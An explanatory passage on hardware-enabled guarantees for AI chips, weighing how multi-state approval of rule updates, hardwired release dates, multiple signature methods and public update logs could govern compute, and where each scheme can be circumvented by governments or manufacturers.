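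Any one of the nine approvers could block a change to the rules, but the current rules would run out only if at least five withheld their signatures. A single state could therefore protect a release date already in the rules, or block the addition of one the founders had left out, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can keep old sanctions in force. A majority could extend the existing rules indefinitely, three months at a time.

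David Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). He wanted the rules to restrict all future rules, so that no update could, for example, make chips report on their owners. The same restriction could protect a release date. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an update could change how the processor accepts later updates. If the approvers can rewrite that process, they can remove the restriction and then the release date. Preventing this would require at least one rule that no update could change.

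A release date would be most secure if it were hardwired into the chip's circuit, where Petrie's later design puts the authorization keys. It would then remain in force despite a change of government, a corrupt manufacturer or a stolen firmware key. But nobody could change the date if it proved to be a mistake, or repair chips already sold if engineers found a flaw in the release mechanism or a quantum computer broke the signature method. Petrie suggests using several different signature methods in each chip to reduce the risk from quantum computers.

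A public log could show which updates the signers had published, but it would be hard to prove that they had not signed another one in secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that proving this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. Hardwiring the release date avoids the problem, but only for one generation of hardware. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, so a government that disliked the date could wait for the next model and have the manufacturer leave the date out.
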